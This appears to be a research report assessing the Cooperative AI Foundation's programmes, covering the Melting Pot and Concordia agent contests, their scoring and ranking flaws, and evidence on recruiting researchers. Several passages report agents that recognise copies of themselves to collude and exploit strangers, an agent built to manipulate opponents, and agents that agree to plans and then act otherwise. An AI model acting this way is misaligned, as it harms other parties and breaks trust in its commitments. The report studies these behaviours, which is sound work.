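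The researchers name several other limits. Some labels applied to only a handful of scenarios, which may be why the entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The model also leaves out which game a scenario belongs to. This could matter a lot for reciprocity, because in the public scenarios the agents that return favours or hold grudges appear only in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up. Trivedi and colleagues had earlier found that the winner was particularly weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its low reciprocity may partly reflect trouble with that one game. For future contests, Tešić and colleagues recommend labels that overlap less and apply to more scenarios.

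### What the contest left behind

The organisers said they would add all the contest's scenarios to the public version of Melting Pot. They also published their starter code, which shrinks the image each agent sees from 88 pixels a side to 11, a 64-fold reduction in pixels. In their tests, agents played about as well with the smaller image. This makes Melting Pot more practical for people with limited computing power. Other researchers have independently built versions of some scenarios that also need less computing power. Team Marlshmallows has released its rules, and Tešić and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone can check the winning strategy and the re-analysis.

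Other researchers still use Melting Pot, though not always for its original purpose of testing how agents adapt to unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) keeps that focus and uses six substrates, including Clean Up and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoDreamer* (2024) leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners and gives all the agents one shared reward, which also removes the conflict of interest. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses four substrates, none of them from the contest.

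These studies show that the suite is useful, but it is two years older than the contest, and researchers could have used it without CAIF's grant. The grant's clearest products are the new scenarios, the record of how 23 teams approached them, and the evidence that agents can score well by cooperating only with their own kind.

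## What did the 2024 Concordia contest show about language-model agents?

CAIF's second contest, at NeurIPS 2024, used conversation in place of Melting Pot's pixel images. Entrants built agents that haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated alliances in ordinary English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agent scored 0.43, and only five of the 25 final entries were clearly better than a ready-made agent from the organisers.

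### A language model runs the world

Concordia is a Google DeepMind software library for simulations whose characters are language models. Its designers borrowed the main idea from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players describe what their characters try to do and a "game master" tells them what happens. In Concordia, the game master is also a language model.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. An agent reads a description of its situation and replies with what it intends to do. The game master decides whether the attempt succeeds, resolves any conflict with other agents' attempts, and tells each agent what it can now see. It also tracks quantities that have to stay consistent, such as money. If an agent with five coins tries to pay ten, the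 game master can reject the payment.

Agents can therefore try things that no programmer anticipated, which was impossible in Melting Pot. But the game master's mistakes also become part of the simulation. If it interprets a vague reply as "yes", the sale goes through. In the contest, a language model also helped turn outcomes into scores, so an agent could lose points because another model misread what happened.

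### The same model for everyone

Every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Entrants wrote the "scaffolding", the code around the model. This code determines which memories to show the model, what to ask it before it acts, and how to turn its answers into one action. It can also do arithmetic or rule out certain moves.

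The organisers describe the design in their report on the contest, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). They also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. A team with more money could not buy a better model or more thinking time, so if one entry reliably beat another, the reason had to be in the code.

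This makes the entries comparable but leaves a lot untested. A routine that helps a small model may be useless to a larger one that already does the same thing unprompted. We also learn little about how agents built on different companies' models would interact, because the strangers in these games shared a model with the agents they met. Smith and colleagues report that Gemma sometimes produced nothing relevant to the game, so a low score may mean that an agent failed to follow the game rather than that it was unwilling to cooperate.

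### Five kinds of dilemma

Before the contest began, the organisers wrote five substrates and labelled each with the skills they expected it to require, so the results could not influence the labels.

| Substrate | Situation | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends choose a pub. Each has a favourite but wants company, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
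| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and have to satisfy influential villagers at home | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Labour collective action | Workers decide each day whether to strike. A large enough strike raises everyone's wages, but anyone who keeps working still gets paid | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
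| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

During the development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score. For the evaluation, the organisers used 14 hidden scenarios with new partners, in resident and visitor modes as in 2023. Each character also had a life history that its designer never saw. The organisers call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Most of the new partners were open to cooperation, but the organisers included some who were not, to test whether agents could protect themselves.

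The hidden scenarios made it much harder to win with a separate set of hand-written rules for each map, as the 2023 winner had. But the organisers had only moved the same five dilemmas to other times and places and changed the number of players, so a team that had prepared for haggling still faced it. Even so, several participants said their agents had scored much higher in development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect that those agents were too closely fitted to the practice scenarios.

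### From a fruit stall to a score

Suppose Ana's agent plays a fruit seller and Ben's plays a buyer. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the seller paid 2 coins for a crate of apples, the buyer can resell it for 6, and the game allows any price from 1 to 6.

1. The game master tells Ana's agent that a buyer has arrived.
2. Her scaffolding finds the relevant memories and asks the model what this buyer might pay. It then asks for an action, and the model replies that the seller wants 5 coins.
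3. The game master passes the offer to Ben's agent, which accepts.
4. The game master moves the coins and the crate. Ana has made 3 coins and Ben has made 1.

The organisers then converted rewards to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (reward − lowest possible reward) ÷ (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward)

Ana could have lost 1 coin, at a price of 1, or made 4, at a price of 6. Her score is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the talks had failed, she would have made nothing and scored 0.2. Ben could have made anything from 0 to 5 coins, so he scores 0.2 for the deal and would have scored 0 without it.

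Whatever price the two agents agree on, their scores add up to 1, so two perfect cooperators would average 0.5. That makes the contest's overall average of 0.43 hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues read it as leaving considerable room for progress. There surely was some, but in games like this one the two sides can't both reach the top of the scale.

As in 2023, the organisers scored each agent on its individual returns and relied on the design of the games to reward cooperation. In the theoretical part of their paper, Smith and colleagues propose a different measure, the share of players who end up cooperating.

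Different scenarios had different settings, so the organisers ranked the entries with Elo, the rating system from chess. In effect, an entry wins a comparison if it does better than another in the same scenario, and its rating rises more the higher the other entry's rating was. On the usual scale, an entry rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between the two.

### Who took part

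The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) reported 197 participants, 878 submission attempts and 25 final entries. In CAIF's *Concordia Contest* (March 2025), Chandler Smith wrote that the primary goal had been to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, and that finding out which designs cooperate best was secondary. Some teams had met at a weekend hackathon in September 2024, which CAIF ran with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), a notice from a research centre at MIT, gives its prize pool as $2,000.

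The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Concordia Contest 2024*, offered $10,000 in prizes, $10,000 in travel grants and $50,000 in computing credits. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, with Google DeepMind as co-sponsor. If that money came from the same fund, about a third of the credits went unused, even though 14 of the 20 teams that answered the organisers' survey said a lack of computing power had held them back. This may be because the credits were only for people from under-resourced and under-represented groups, who had to apply by 5 October, 17 days after the planned start of the development phase.

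The survey also asked entrants to rate their own skills, and those who rated themselves highly at programming and at working with open-source code tended to finish higher. Self-rated knowledge of machine learning made almost no difference, and those who rated their knowledge of game theory highly did slightly worse. These are self-ratings from at most 20 teams, so the exact correlations mean little. But the contest seems to have rewarded skill at working with an unfamiliar, changing code base more than study of cooperation. Teams complained of errors in the tutorial and of a change to the evaluation model halfway through the contest.

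### The leader finished last

The top five entries then played with each other in a cross-play round. The organisers added their own baseline, rational_agent, so Smith and colleagues sometimes count five finalists and sometimes six. The ideas in the table come from the entrants' own descriptions.

| Entry | Main idea | Rating in first round | Rating in final |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Look for common ground with others without forgetting one's own expected profit | 1564 (4th) | 1561 |
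| fluffyagent_v16 | Work out the rules and the other players, then reason about them as a "trusted advisor" | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | Rate the possible loss from each action out of 10, then choose the smallest expected loss | 1562 (5th) | 1533 |
| super_agent | Imagine what each of the others is thinking, and avoid risk | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 |
| rational_agent | The organisers' baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 |
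| MegaMind | Pick one of several "expert" personalities to counter the opponents | 1588 (1st) | 1433 |

Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University who entered alone, won the contest. Smith and colleagues ranked the finalists using Elo and three voting rules and got the same top three in the same order with all four methods, so his victory in the final looks solid.

Cha's place in the final was much less secure. Only 26 points separated first from fifth in the first round, so the leader would be expected to beat the fifth-placed entry 54 times in 100. The sixth-placed entry missed the final by 4 points. When the researchers re-ranked the first round by other methods, Cha's agent, the eventual winner, came second, fourth, eighth or 13th, so it might not have qualified under a different but equally reasonable method.

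MegaMind, by contrast, led the first round, against unfamiliar agents written by the organisers, but finished below the baseline among the other finalists. The three voting rules put it fourth rather than last, so it may not have been as weak as its rating suggests. The contest was meant to find agents that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners, but success with one set of partners was a poor guide to success with the next.

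The Cooperative AI Foundation says that 15 entries beat its highest baseline, rational_agent, which matches that agent's 16th place in the Elo table. Smith and colleagues also ran a statistical model that allows for chance and for differences between scenarios, and found that only five entries were significantly better. Most of the rest were about as good as rational_agent or significantly worse. The 25 teams therefore produced few clear improvements in two months of work, at least for this model.

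Two teams tried something like the recognition signal that worked so well in 2023. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock tried to tell whether it was among potential colluders and changed its strategy accordingly. They finished 20th and 23rd by Elo. Recognising a copy is probably harder in conversation than on a map where agents can fire coloured beams, but two entries are too few to show that the approach no longer works.

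### Weak at persuasion, or at everything except haggling?

To find out where the agents went wrong, Smith and colleagues compared their scores with the skill labels. Each of five labels was associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Other researchers call discouraging antisocial behaviour "norm enforcement", and an agent that is merely pleasant to everyone can't do it. In the labour game, for example, Ben can keep working while Ana and the others strike, and collect both his daily wage and any pay rise they win. If nobody persuades him to join them or punishes him for working, others will copy him and the strike will fail.

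The researchers then estimated each agent's abilities with Measurement Layouts, the method Tešić and colleagues used on the 2023 results. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The skill labels are weak evidence of which skills agents lack, however. Persuasion applies to every game except haggling, coordination only to the pub game, and convention following only to the reality show, so a label's effect is hard to separate from the other features of those games. Low scores on persuasion may show only that agents did worse outside the haggling game, perhaps because the other games have more characters or are harder to follow. The researchers take the drop in scores as a sign that their benchmark tests the intended skills, but they would have seen the same drop if those games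 were simply harder. Scenarios that differ only in one skill would separate the two explanations.

Many entrants complained that their agents said one thing and did another. An agent might agree to a plan in conversation and then act as though it had not. When the organisers examined the records, they also found agents that got distracted, acted selfishly or lost track of their goals, and they often blamed Gemma. These complaints point to a problem more basic than difficulty with persuasion or with punishing promise-breakers, because an agent that forgets its own promises will fail at both.

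Part of this evidence comes from another language model, which summarised the agents' behaviour and rated them from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy. Higher ratings correlated with higher returns. These ratings need care, because a grader that looks only at the tone of a conversation can't tell good bargaining from giving in. In one published example, a seller called Maeve says that her bruised apples cost her 2 coins each, then offers them at 1.5 and later at 1.25. The summary praises her adaptability, patience and "cooperative intent". If she was telling the truth about the cost, the last price would lose her 0.75 coins an apple, which could still be sensible if the apples would otherwise rot. She might also have been bluffing about what she paid.

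### Newer models and a newer Concordia

All these results come from one small 2024 model. No one appears to have published a rerun of the contest's scenarios with newer models, so the best available evidence about them comes from other tests.

That evidence is mixed. In the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, models with better foresight kept the lake's fish from running out for longer, so stronger models should make fewer of the mistakes that entrants blamed on Gemma, such as losing track of the game. But in CoopEval, recent models that played to win mostly defected until the researchers changed the rules.

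Neither test is similar enough to Concordia to predict how a model would score in it. The agents in CoopEval's basic games could not talk before playing, as the contestants in Concordia's reality show scenario can, and neither test measures persuasion directly. A newer model might do far better in the contest's scenarios because it understands them, or it might use that understanding to exploit its partners, and the individual scores alone would not show which had happened.

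Researchers who want to find out will probably use a newer version of the software, since the contest ran on Concordia 1.8.9 and Google DeepMind released version 2.0 in 2025. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (2025), the game master is now built from interchangeable parts, as the agents are, and users can choose ready-made characters and game masters, called prefabs, instead of writing new code. Researchers can also save a simulation partway through.

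*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents can act one after another, as in a conversation, all at once, as in a market where everybody submits a bid, or whenever they like, as on social media. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can replace only its planning component and run the scenario again. If the score improves, planning was probably the problem. This diagnoses a weakness more directly than the contest's skill labels do, because only one component changes.

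Vezhnevets and colleagues also warn that no scenario can serve equally well as a fair test, a gripping story and a realistic simulation. A fair test needs standard conditions and clear measures of success, while a good story may need the game master to bend the rules. The contest had to compromise, since its open-ended conversations are more lifelike than a payoff table but harder to score.

People outside CAIF's network also use the library. In *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), United Nations University announces a free web application that lets people set up Concordia simulations without programming. But Concordia, like Melting Pot, existed before CAIF built a contest on it.

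### Does the ranking reward spite?

The final had another weakness, unrelated to language models. If a contest rewards people for their rank, and they play against the people they are ranked with, they can gain by hurting an opponent even when this doesn't raise their own score. Caspar Oesterheld describes this general problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

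Suppose Ana and Ben are tied at the top of the ranking with one crate of apples left to trade. Ben's agent offers 3 coins for it. If Ana's agent accepts, Ana makes a profit of 1 coin and Ben makes 3. If it refuses, neither makes anything. An agent maximizing profit would accept, but one trying to finish first would refuse, because the trade would leave Ana two coins behind Ben. The ranking therefore gives Ana's agent a reason to refuse a deal that benefits both sides.

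In Oesterheld's own, harsher example, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma occasionally get a chance to secretly remove 100 points from their opponent's score without losing any of their own. A player who wants only a high score has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank always should, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

Oesterheld thinks this incentive matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. A contest with only two entrants is zero-sum, but the incentive weakens as more enter, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival.

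His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Entrants play only against the other group, but the organisers rank them only against their own group, so nobody gains from an opponent's loss. Conferences similarly avoid asking researchers to review papers that compete with their own.

This design gives less information about each entrant. With 40 entrants, each would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld's post says 19, but the other group has 20 members.) If the choice of opponents is the main source of luck, the uncertainty in each average score grows by about 40%. The design also produces two winners, who have faced different opponents.

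Concordia's first round largely avoided this problem because entrants played against characters that the organisers had written and did not rank. The problem could arise in the final, where six agents played and were ranked against each other. With so few agents, any opponent could be a serious rival.

That doesn't mean spite decided the result. Teams had to submit their agents before they knew who would reach the final, so a spiteful agent first had to do well among strangers it gained nothing by hurting, and then identify its new partners as rivals. Smith and colleagues report no such behaviour among the finalists. They do include a description of an agent called peace_agent, whose designers saw the contest as "a zero-sum competitive environment" and tried to manipulate opponents by repeating and altering their statements, but no entry of that name appears in the rankings.

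Splitting six finalists into two groups would have left each with only three opponents. The organisers could have followed the same principle more easily by having each of the five leading entries play all 20 that had already been knocked out. These opponents would have been unfamiliar, and no finalist would have gained by hurting them.

Neither version would stop agents from exploiting others for gain, as the 2023 winner's agents did to strangers who weren't ranked.

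Oesterheld also points out that outsiders can undo the remedy if the organisers publish every entry's code. Anyone can then run all the entries against each other and announce an overall winner, which gives entrants who care about that unofficial title a reason to be spiteful again. Smith and colleagues did release the agents' code, which lets other researchers check the results. A future contest that splits its entrants would have to choose between publishing the code to make its results easy to check and withholding it to avoid rewarding spite.

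## Did the programmes bring new researchers into the field?

CAIF's programmes probably brought some new researchers into the field, but they seem to have done more to keep and connect researchers already in it. Most of the grant recipients with a clear publication record had worked on cooperation or a related problem before CAIF funded them. The recipients most likely to be newcomers come from peace research and psychology, and none of them is an economist.

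### Entering, staying and relabelling

Three hypothetical researchers, Clara, David and Elif, attend the same summer school. Clara is an economist who has studied cartels for ten years, and afterwards she begins to train pricing agents to see when they collude. David already trains agents to play social dilemmas. He had planned to leave for a job in advertising, but he decides to stay because of the school. Elif designs teams of warehouse robots that all work for one company. She starts calling this work cooperative AI but keeps writing the same kind of papers.

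A survey a year later would find all three working on "cooperative AI", although only Clara has come from another subject.

| | What changes | Evidence that would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry (Clara) | The subject of the research | No papers on cooperation for several years before the programme, and several after it | Someone with a long but unpublished interest looks like a newcomer |
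| Retention (David) | How long or how much a person works on the subject | Similar people who missed the programme left sooner | Most students stay for a few years anyway, because a PhD lasts that long |
| Relabelling (Elif) | The name | The same problems, methods and references under a new heading | A new name sometimes comes before a real change |

People can relabel their work in good faith. In March 2021, two months before CAIF's launch, Jun Shern wrote in online notes on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the term "gives a name to the collection of ideas and interests I've had", which included multi-agent learning, human preferences and social good. This was a natural response to the paper, since Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI researchers to "explicitly focus effort on this class of problems", and many people already worked on such problems. A shared name helps people find each other's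 work, but a funder shouldn't count someone who adopts it for existing interests as a new researcher.

### What the impact report measured

CAIF's main self-assessment is its 2025 impact report, which covers its work from its founding to the end of 2024. In her introduction, Tilli picks out seven activities from 2024. For five, she gives only what CAIF did, such as how many fellows it chose or how much money it awarded. For the other two, the summer school and the retreat, she relies on what attendees reported. The 74% of summer-school attendees who felt more motivated could include Clara, David and Elif.

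The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) says that the first summer school aimed to increase the number of researchers in the field. The trustees tracked success mainly by whether the foundation had completed its activities, and promised to measure outcomes from 2024 onwards. A year later, the foundation still judged itself mainly on short-term execution. It listed 11 tasks for 2024 and marked nine as complete. One of these was to run a summer school, which counted as complete once the school had taken place, regardless of who attended.

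The trustees' list of achievements for 2024 also repeats Tilli's seven items in nearly the same words, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

Tilli's warning that such work takes years to show results is fair. A student who discovered the subject at the 2023 school and then started a four-year PhD would finish in 2027 at the earliest. But CAIF could have published what its participants were working on before they came without waiting for those results. It already had much of this information, since fellowship applicants send a CV and a research proposal. Anyone who wants to distinguish newcomers from people already in the field now has to reconstruct it from publication lists.

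The trustees expected the impact report to begin the tracking of "outcomes against expectations from year to year". By 9 September 2026, the foundation had not listed a second report on its blog.

No outsider appears to have published an assessment of whether CAIF brings people into the field. The Charity Commission confirms that the charity reports on time and publishes its income and spending, but it doesn't rate results. AI Safety South Africa, one of CAIF's partners, has come closer to counting new entrants. Its appeal on Manifund credited its founder, Leo Hyams, with supporting at least ten people in "making major career decisions to pivot into AI safety". This is more useful than an attendance count because it concerns people changing subject. However, the figure comes from Hyams's own organisation, covers AI safety in general, and predates the Cape Town fellowship.

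### Game theorists

Game theorists were the easiest group for CAIF to reach, because the ones it funded already worked in computer science and the 2020 workshop had attracted many game theory papers before CAIF existed.

The table compares seven grants, some of them to game theorists, with what the recipients had done before.

| Recipient and first year of grant | Subject of the grant | Earlier work |
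|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, 2021 | Game theory for agents that others can read | Games in which players commit to give up some of their options, 2017 and 2018 |
| Foerster, 2021 | Agents that influence how others learn | A learning method for doing this, 2018 |
| Barfuss, 2023 | When learning agents cooperate unprompted | Equations that describe groups of learning agents, 2019 |
| Halpern, 2023 | A definition of intention | Formal definitions of intention and blame, written with Kleiman-Weiner, 2018 |
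| Jaques, 2023 | Cooperation and negotiation in language models | Agents that learn by watching others, 2020 and 2021 |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2024 | Games in which a leader commits first | A method for learning to play such games, 2023 |
| Procaccia, 2024 | Voting on how an AI system acts | Research on voting and fair division, before 2021 |

Established researchers are the easiest to trace, so this isn't a random sample. Jaques changed direction the most, from agents in simulated worlds to language models. The others mostly got money to continue research they had already begun.

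CAIF may have been content to fund professors with strong records in the field, because even they may lack the staff to take the next step. But the stronger a professor's record, the less the grant can count as recruiting a new researcher.

Some game theorists broadened their work. Conitzer's lab started with theory about agents that can read each other, and by 2026 it was also testing language models with Zhijing Jin's group in Toronto. Dafoe and colleagues had hoped for this kind of exchange, although both groups are in computer science.

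### Economists

Economists have hardly appeared in CAIF's programmes, even as speakers. The closest to economists were Hadfield and Muthukrishna, who spoke at the NeurIPS workshops. None of the 17 grants or first 30 PhD fellowships is known to have gone to an economist.

CAIF's fellowship is open to students in any department, so its rules don't exclude economists. A more likely obstacle is that economists build careers on papers in economics journals. A poster at a machine-learning conference can help a computer scientist's career straight away, but it does little for an economist looking for a job in an economics department.

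Economists may also be doing relevant research without CAIF. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues could already cite economic work on whether pricing algorithms learn to collude. Economists who do such work needn't call it cooperative AI or apply for a grant. Their absence from CAIF's lists therefore shows that the charity has not attracted them, but it is little evidence of how many economists study the subject.

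Researchers from two other human sciences are more likely to be newcomers to the field. Sophia Hatz, the peace researcher at Uppsala, received CAIF's first early-career grant. She was already working on AI, and CAIF describes her as the leader of a working group on international AI governance. But her grant is for measuring whether AI agents can coerce others, which is more technical than most governance research, so it may have taken her into a new area.

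Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist at Stanford, may have made a similar move. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, his project with Dorsa Sadigh builds on models of how people judge physical causes, such as whether one ball knocked another off course. The two planned to apply these models to agents that help or hinder each other. If Hatz or Gerstenberg keeps publishing on cooperation with AI after the funding ends, that would be good evidence of entry into the field.

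### Machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers are the largest group in CAIF's programmes and the hardest to classify as new or not new to the field. Multi-agent reinforcement learning was already a busy subject before CAIF began. By one count, Google Scholar indexed nearly 10,000 papers on it in 2020, though such searches also pick up papers that only mention the term. A researcher who moves from studying agents with a shared goal to studying agents with conflicting goals has hardly changed fields. CAIF might still value such a move highly, given its priorities for grants.

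The contests are the most promising place to look for newcomers, because anyone who could program an agent could enter. The Concordia contest had 197 participants. In a few weeks, a research assistant could compare what they published in the two years before the contest with what they published in the two years after.

### People who keep coming back

Several people appear in more than one programme, but that alone does not show that the programmes succeeded. Akbir Khan received a small grant for opponent shaping in 2023, helped to organise the Melting Pot contest that year, and later joined Anthropic. The grant and the contest fell in the same year, so neither clearly led to the other. His job shows that an AI company valued him, but whether he stayed in cooperative AI depends on what he works on there.

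Manuela Chacon-Chamorro entered one of CAIF's contests and attended the 2025 summer school. In her account of the school, she divides her research on cooperative resilience into four stages: defining it, measuring it, finding out what makes agents resilient, and designing resilient agents. She had developed the first two in a paper before she arrived, and the poster she brought covered part of the third. If the school influenced her research, it most likely did so in the later stages.

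Claude Formanek was in the first group of PhD fellows and managed research for the Cape Town fellowship. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Formanek won the prize for best poster at the Toronto school in August 2026, with a poster on datasets for "social offline reinforcement learning", in which agents learn from recordings of earlier play. In 2023, Formanek had helped publish datasets for training groups of agents this way, mostly for teams with a shared goal. The fellowship may therefore have encouraged a shift towards social problems, but Formanek was already a multi-agent researcher.

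Joseph Low and Oscar Duys appear even more often. They developed Habermolt as fellows in Cape Town and presented it at the closing showcase there, then again in Seoul in July. In August they received an honourable mention in Toronto for a poster on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, the idea behind Habermolt. A tally of appearances would count essentially the same project three times.

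No career history, however detailed, can show CAIF's effect on any of these people, because nobody can observe the research they would have done without CAIF.

Judging the programmes by the people who return can make them look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 students attend a school that has no effect, and 40 of them stay in the field for other reasons. CAIF will find its next fellows, mentors and prize winners among those 40, because the other 60 have stopped applying, and each one who returns will look like a success for the school.

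For its 2026 fellowship, the Cooperative AI Foundation looked for applicants with "a clear commitment" to multi-agent problems and cooperation. This is a sensible way to find people who will finish their projects, but it favours applicants who would have stayed in the field anyway.

### Would a count of papers help?

Nobody appears to have published a count, by year and discipline, of papers that use the term "cooperative AI" or cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Such a count would be useful, but relabelling could easily distort it. *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (2019) found 2,422 articles by 4,226 authors on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and closely related work, with output rising since the 1980s. If a tenth of those authors adopted the new label without changing their research, there would appear to be about 420 more cooperative AI researchers,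 twice the number of places at all four of CAIF's summer schools combined.

Totals also need to be compared with growth in the wider field. If papers on cooperative AI rise from 50 a year to 150 while papers on all multi-agent systems also triple, cooperative AI has only kept pace. Gaps in the data can also affect totals. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) shows a drop in one subfield's papers in 2012, but only because the relevant conferences didn't take place that year.

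It would be better to repeat the 2020 citation analysis on papers from 2021 to 2026, using the same keywords. In that analysis, Dafoe and colleagues found that studies of pure conflict took a much larger share of citations in machine learning than in economics. If machine learning's share fell towards that of economics, that would mean machine-learning researchers had turned to problems with some common interest. The keywords are crude, but they pick out research by its content, so Elif's new description of her robots wouldn't affect the result.

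### Did AI agents do the recruiting?

Even a large change in the literature might have little to do with the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). CAIF received 240 fellowship applications for 2026 and wrote of "a rapidly growing interest in cooperative AI". It put the increase at 35%, though the lower of its counts for the first round, 150, would make it 60%. Over the same period, companies were putting agents built on language models into everyday use. Students whose own agents have to deal with other people's agents can see without CAIF's help that the agents might come into conflict.

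Interest in AI was growing long before CAIF began in 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* shows the number of papers rising in all five subfields it covers, and rising faster after 2015. The study attributes this to deep learning and the growing supply of data. Almost any new AI programme could have expected more applicants each year.

The timing makes it hard to separate the two explanations, because CAIF spent only £92,000 in 2022, then more than £4 million over the next two years, just as chatbots and then agents became common. The NeurIPS workshops, the first seminars and the two grants that began in 2021, to Conitzer's and Foerster's labs, came before that. The second workshop accepted 35% more papers than the first, so interest may have been growing without language-model agents, but organisers decide how many papers to accept, and two workshops are too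 few to show a trend.

The explanations predict different patterns of growth. If the spread of agents is responsible, research should have grown on all kinds of multi-agent systems, including teams of coding agents that share one owner and one goal. If CAIF had an effect of its own, growth should be stronger on mixed-motive problems, and strongest among people who had contact with it. CAIF's own applications can't show which explanation is right, because CAIF asks for mixed-motive proposals. Applications to other AI safety fellowships would be a better comparison. If these rose just as fast, there would be no need for an explanation specific to CAIF.

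The spread of agents probably explains most of the recent rise in numbers. CAIF is more likely to have influenced which problems people chose to work on. Safe Pareto improvements, for instance, are a specialised idea that a student is unlikely to learn about just by using commercial agents.

### What rejected applicants could reveal

Comparing accepted applicants with those CAIF narrowly rejected would help show whether the programmes brought new researchers into the field. Both groups were interested enough to apply, and both saw the same boom in AI agents. If more of the accepted applicants went on to work in the field, the programme would be a more plausible reason.

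The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) judged 30% of the applications for its first PhD fellowship to be relevant and of high quality. Using its lower count of 150 applications, that is about 45 strong candidates for 16 places, so CAIF turned away roughly 29 of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose it checked on everyone three years later.

| Group | People | Still working on cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|
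| Fellows | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Strong candidates without a place | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| Other applicants | 105 | 11 (10%) |

Of the 134 rejected applicants, 28 (21%) are still in the field. Compared with this whole group, the fellowship seems to raise the share who stay by 54 percentage points, but compared with the strong candidates alone, it raises that share by only 16. The other 38 points reflect CAIF's skill in choosing people who were likely to stay.

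CAIF's accounts record £278,142 for PhD fellowships in 2024, or about £17,400 for each of the 16 fellows. But an effect of 16 percentage points means that the fellowship changed the outcome for only two or three of them, at a cost of more than £100,000 each.

Even 16 points could be too high, because the reviewers presumably had reasons for preferring the 16 fellows to the other 29. The fairest comparison is between applicants who were only just accepted and those who were only just rejected, since a different reviewer might have reversed the decision, but there are very few of them. If 80% of fellows and 60% of near misses stayed in the field, CAIF would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It has chosen 30 fellows in two rounds, so it would need more than five rounds even if every fellow had been only just accepted.

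The summer school has more places, but a week is likely to have a smaller effect than a fellowship lasting several years. To detect a rise from 60% to 70%, CAIF would need around 350 people in each group, which would take about eight years at 45 places a year. Combining results from several programmes or funders would be quicker.

CAIF could also compare the fellows with one another. Eight of the first 16 received full funding as "scholars", and the other eight received the remaining benefits as "affiliates". If both groups go on to do similar work on cooperation, CAIF loses little by no longer offering the stipend. The comparison is imperfect, since some affiliates may have had other funding and some scholars may have been stronger candidates.

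CAIF already has the names it needs for most of this, and publication records are public, so it wouldn't have to rely on a survey of former applicants. Someone who doesn't know which applicants won a place should judge whether each paper is about cooperation, so that neither loyalty to CAIF nor a fashionable title affects the result. To measure entry into the field, CAIF should compare only applicants who had not worked on the subject before.

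A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would still leave out any effect of the call for proposals itself. An economist might first think about AI agents because she sees CAIF's call, write a proposal, narrowly miss a place and carry on with the idea anyway. The comparison would count her as someone who entered the field without CAIF's help, even though its call brought her in.
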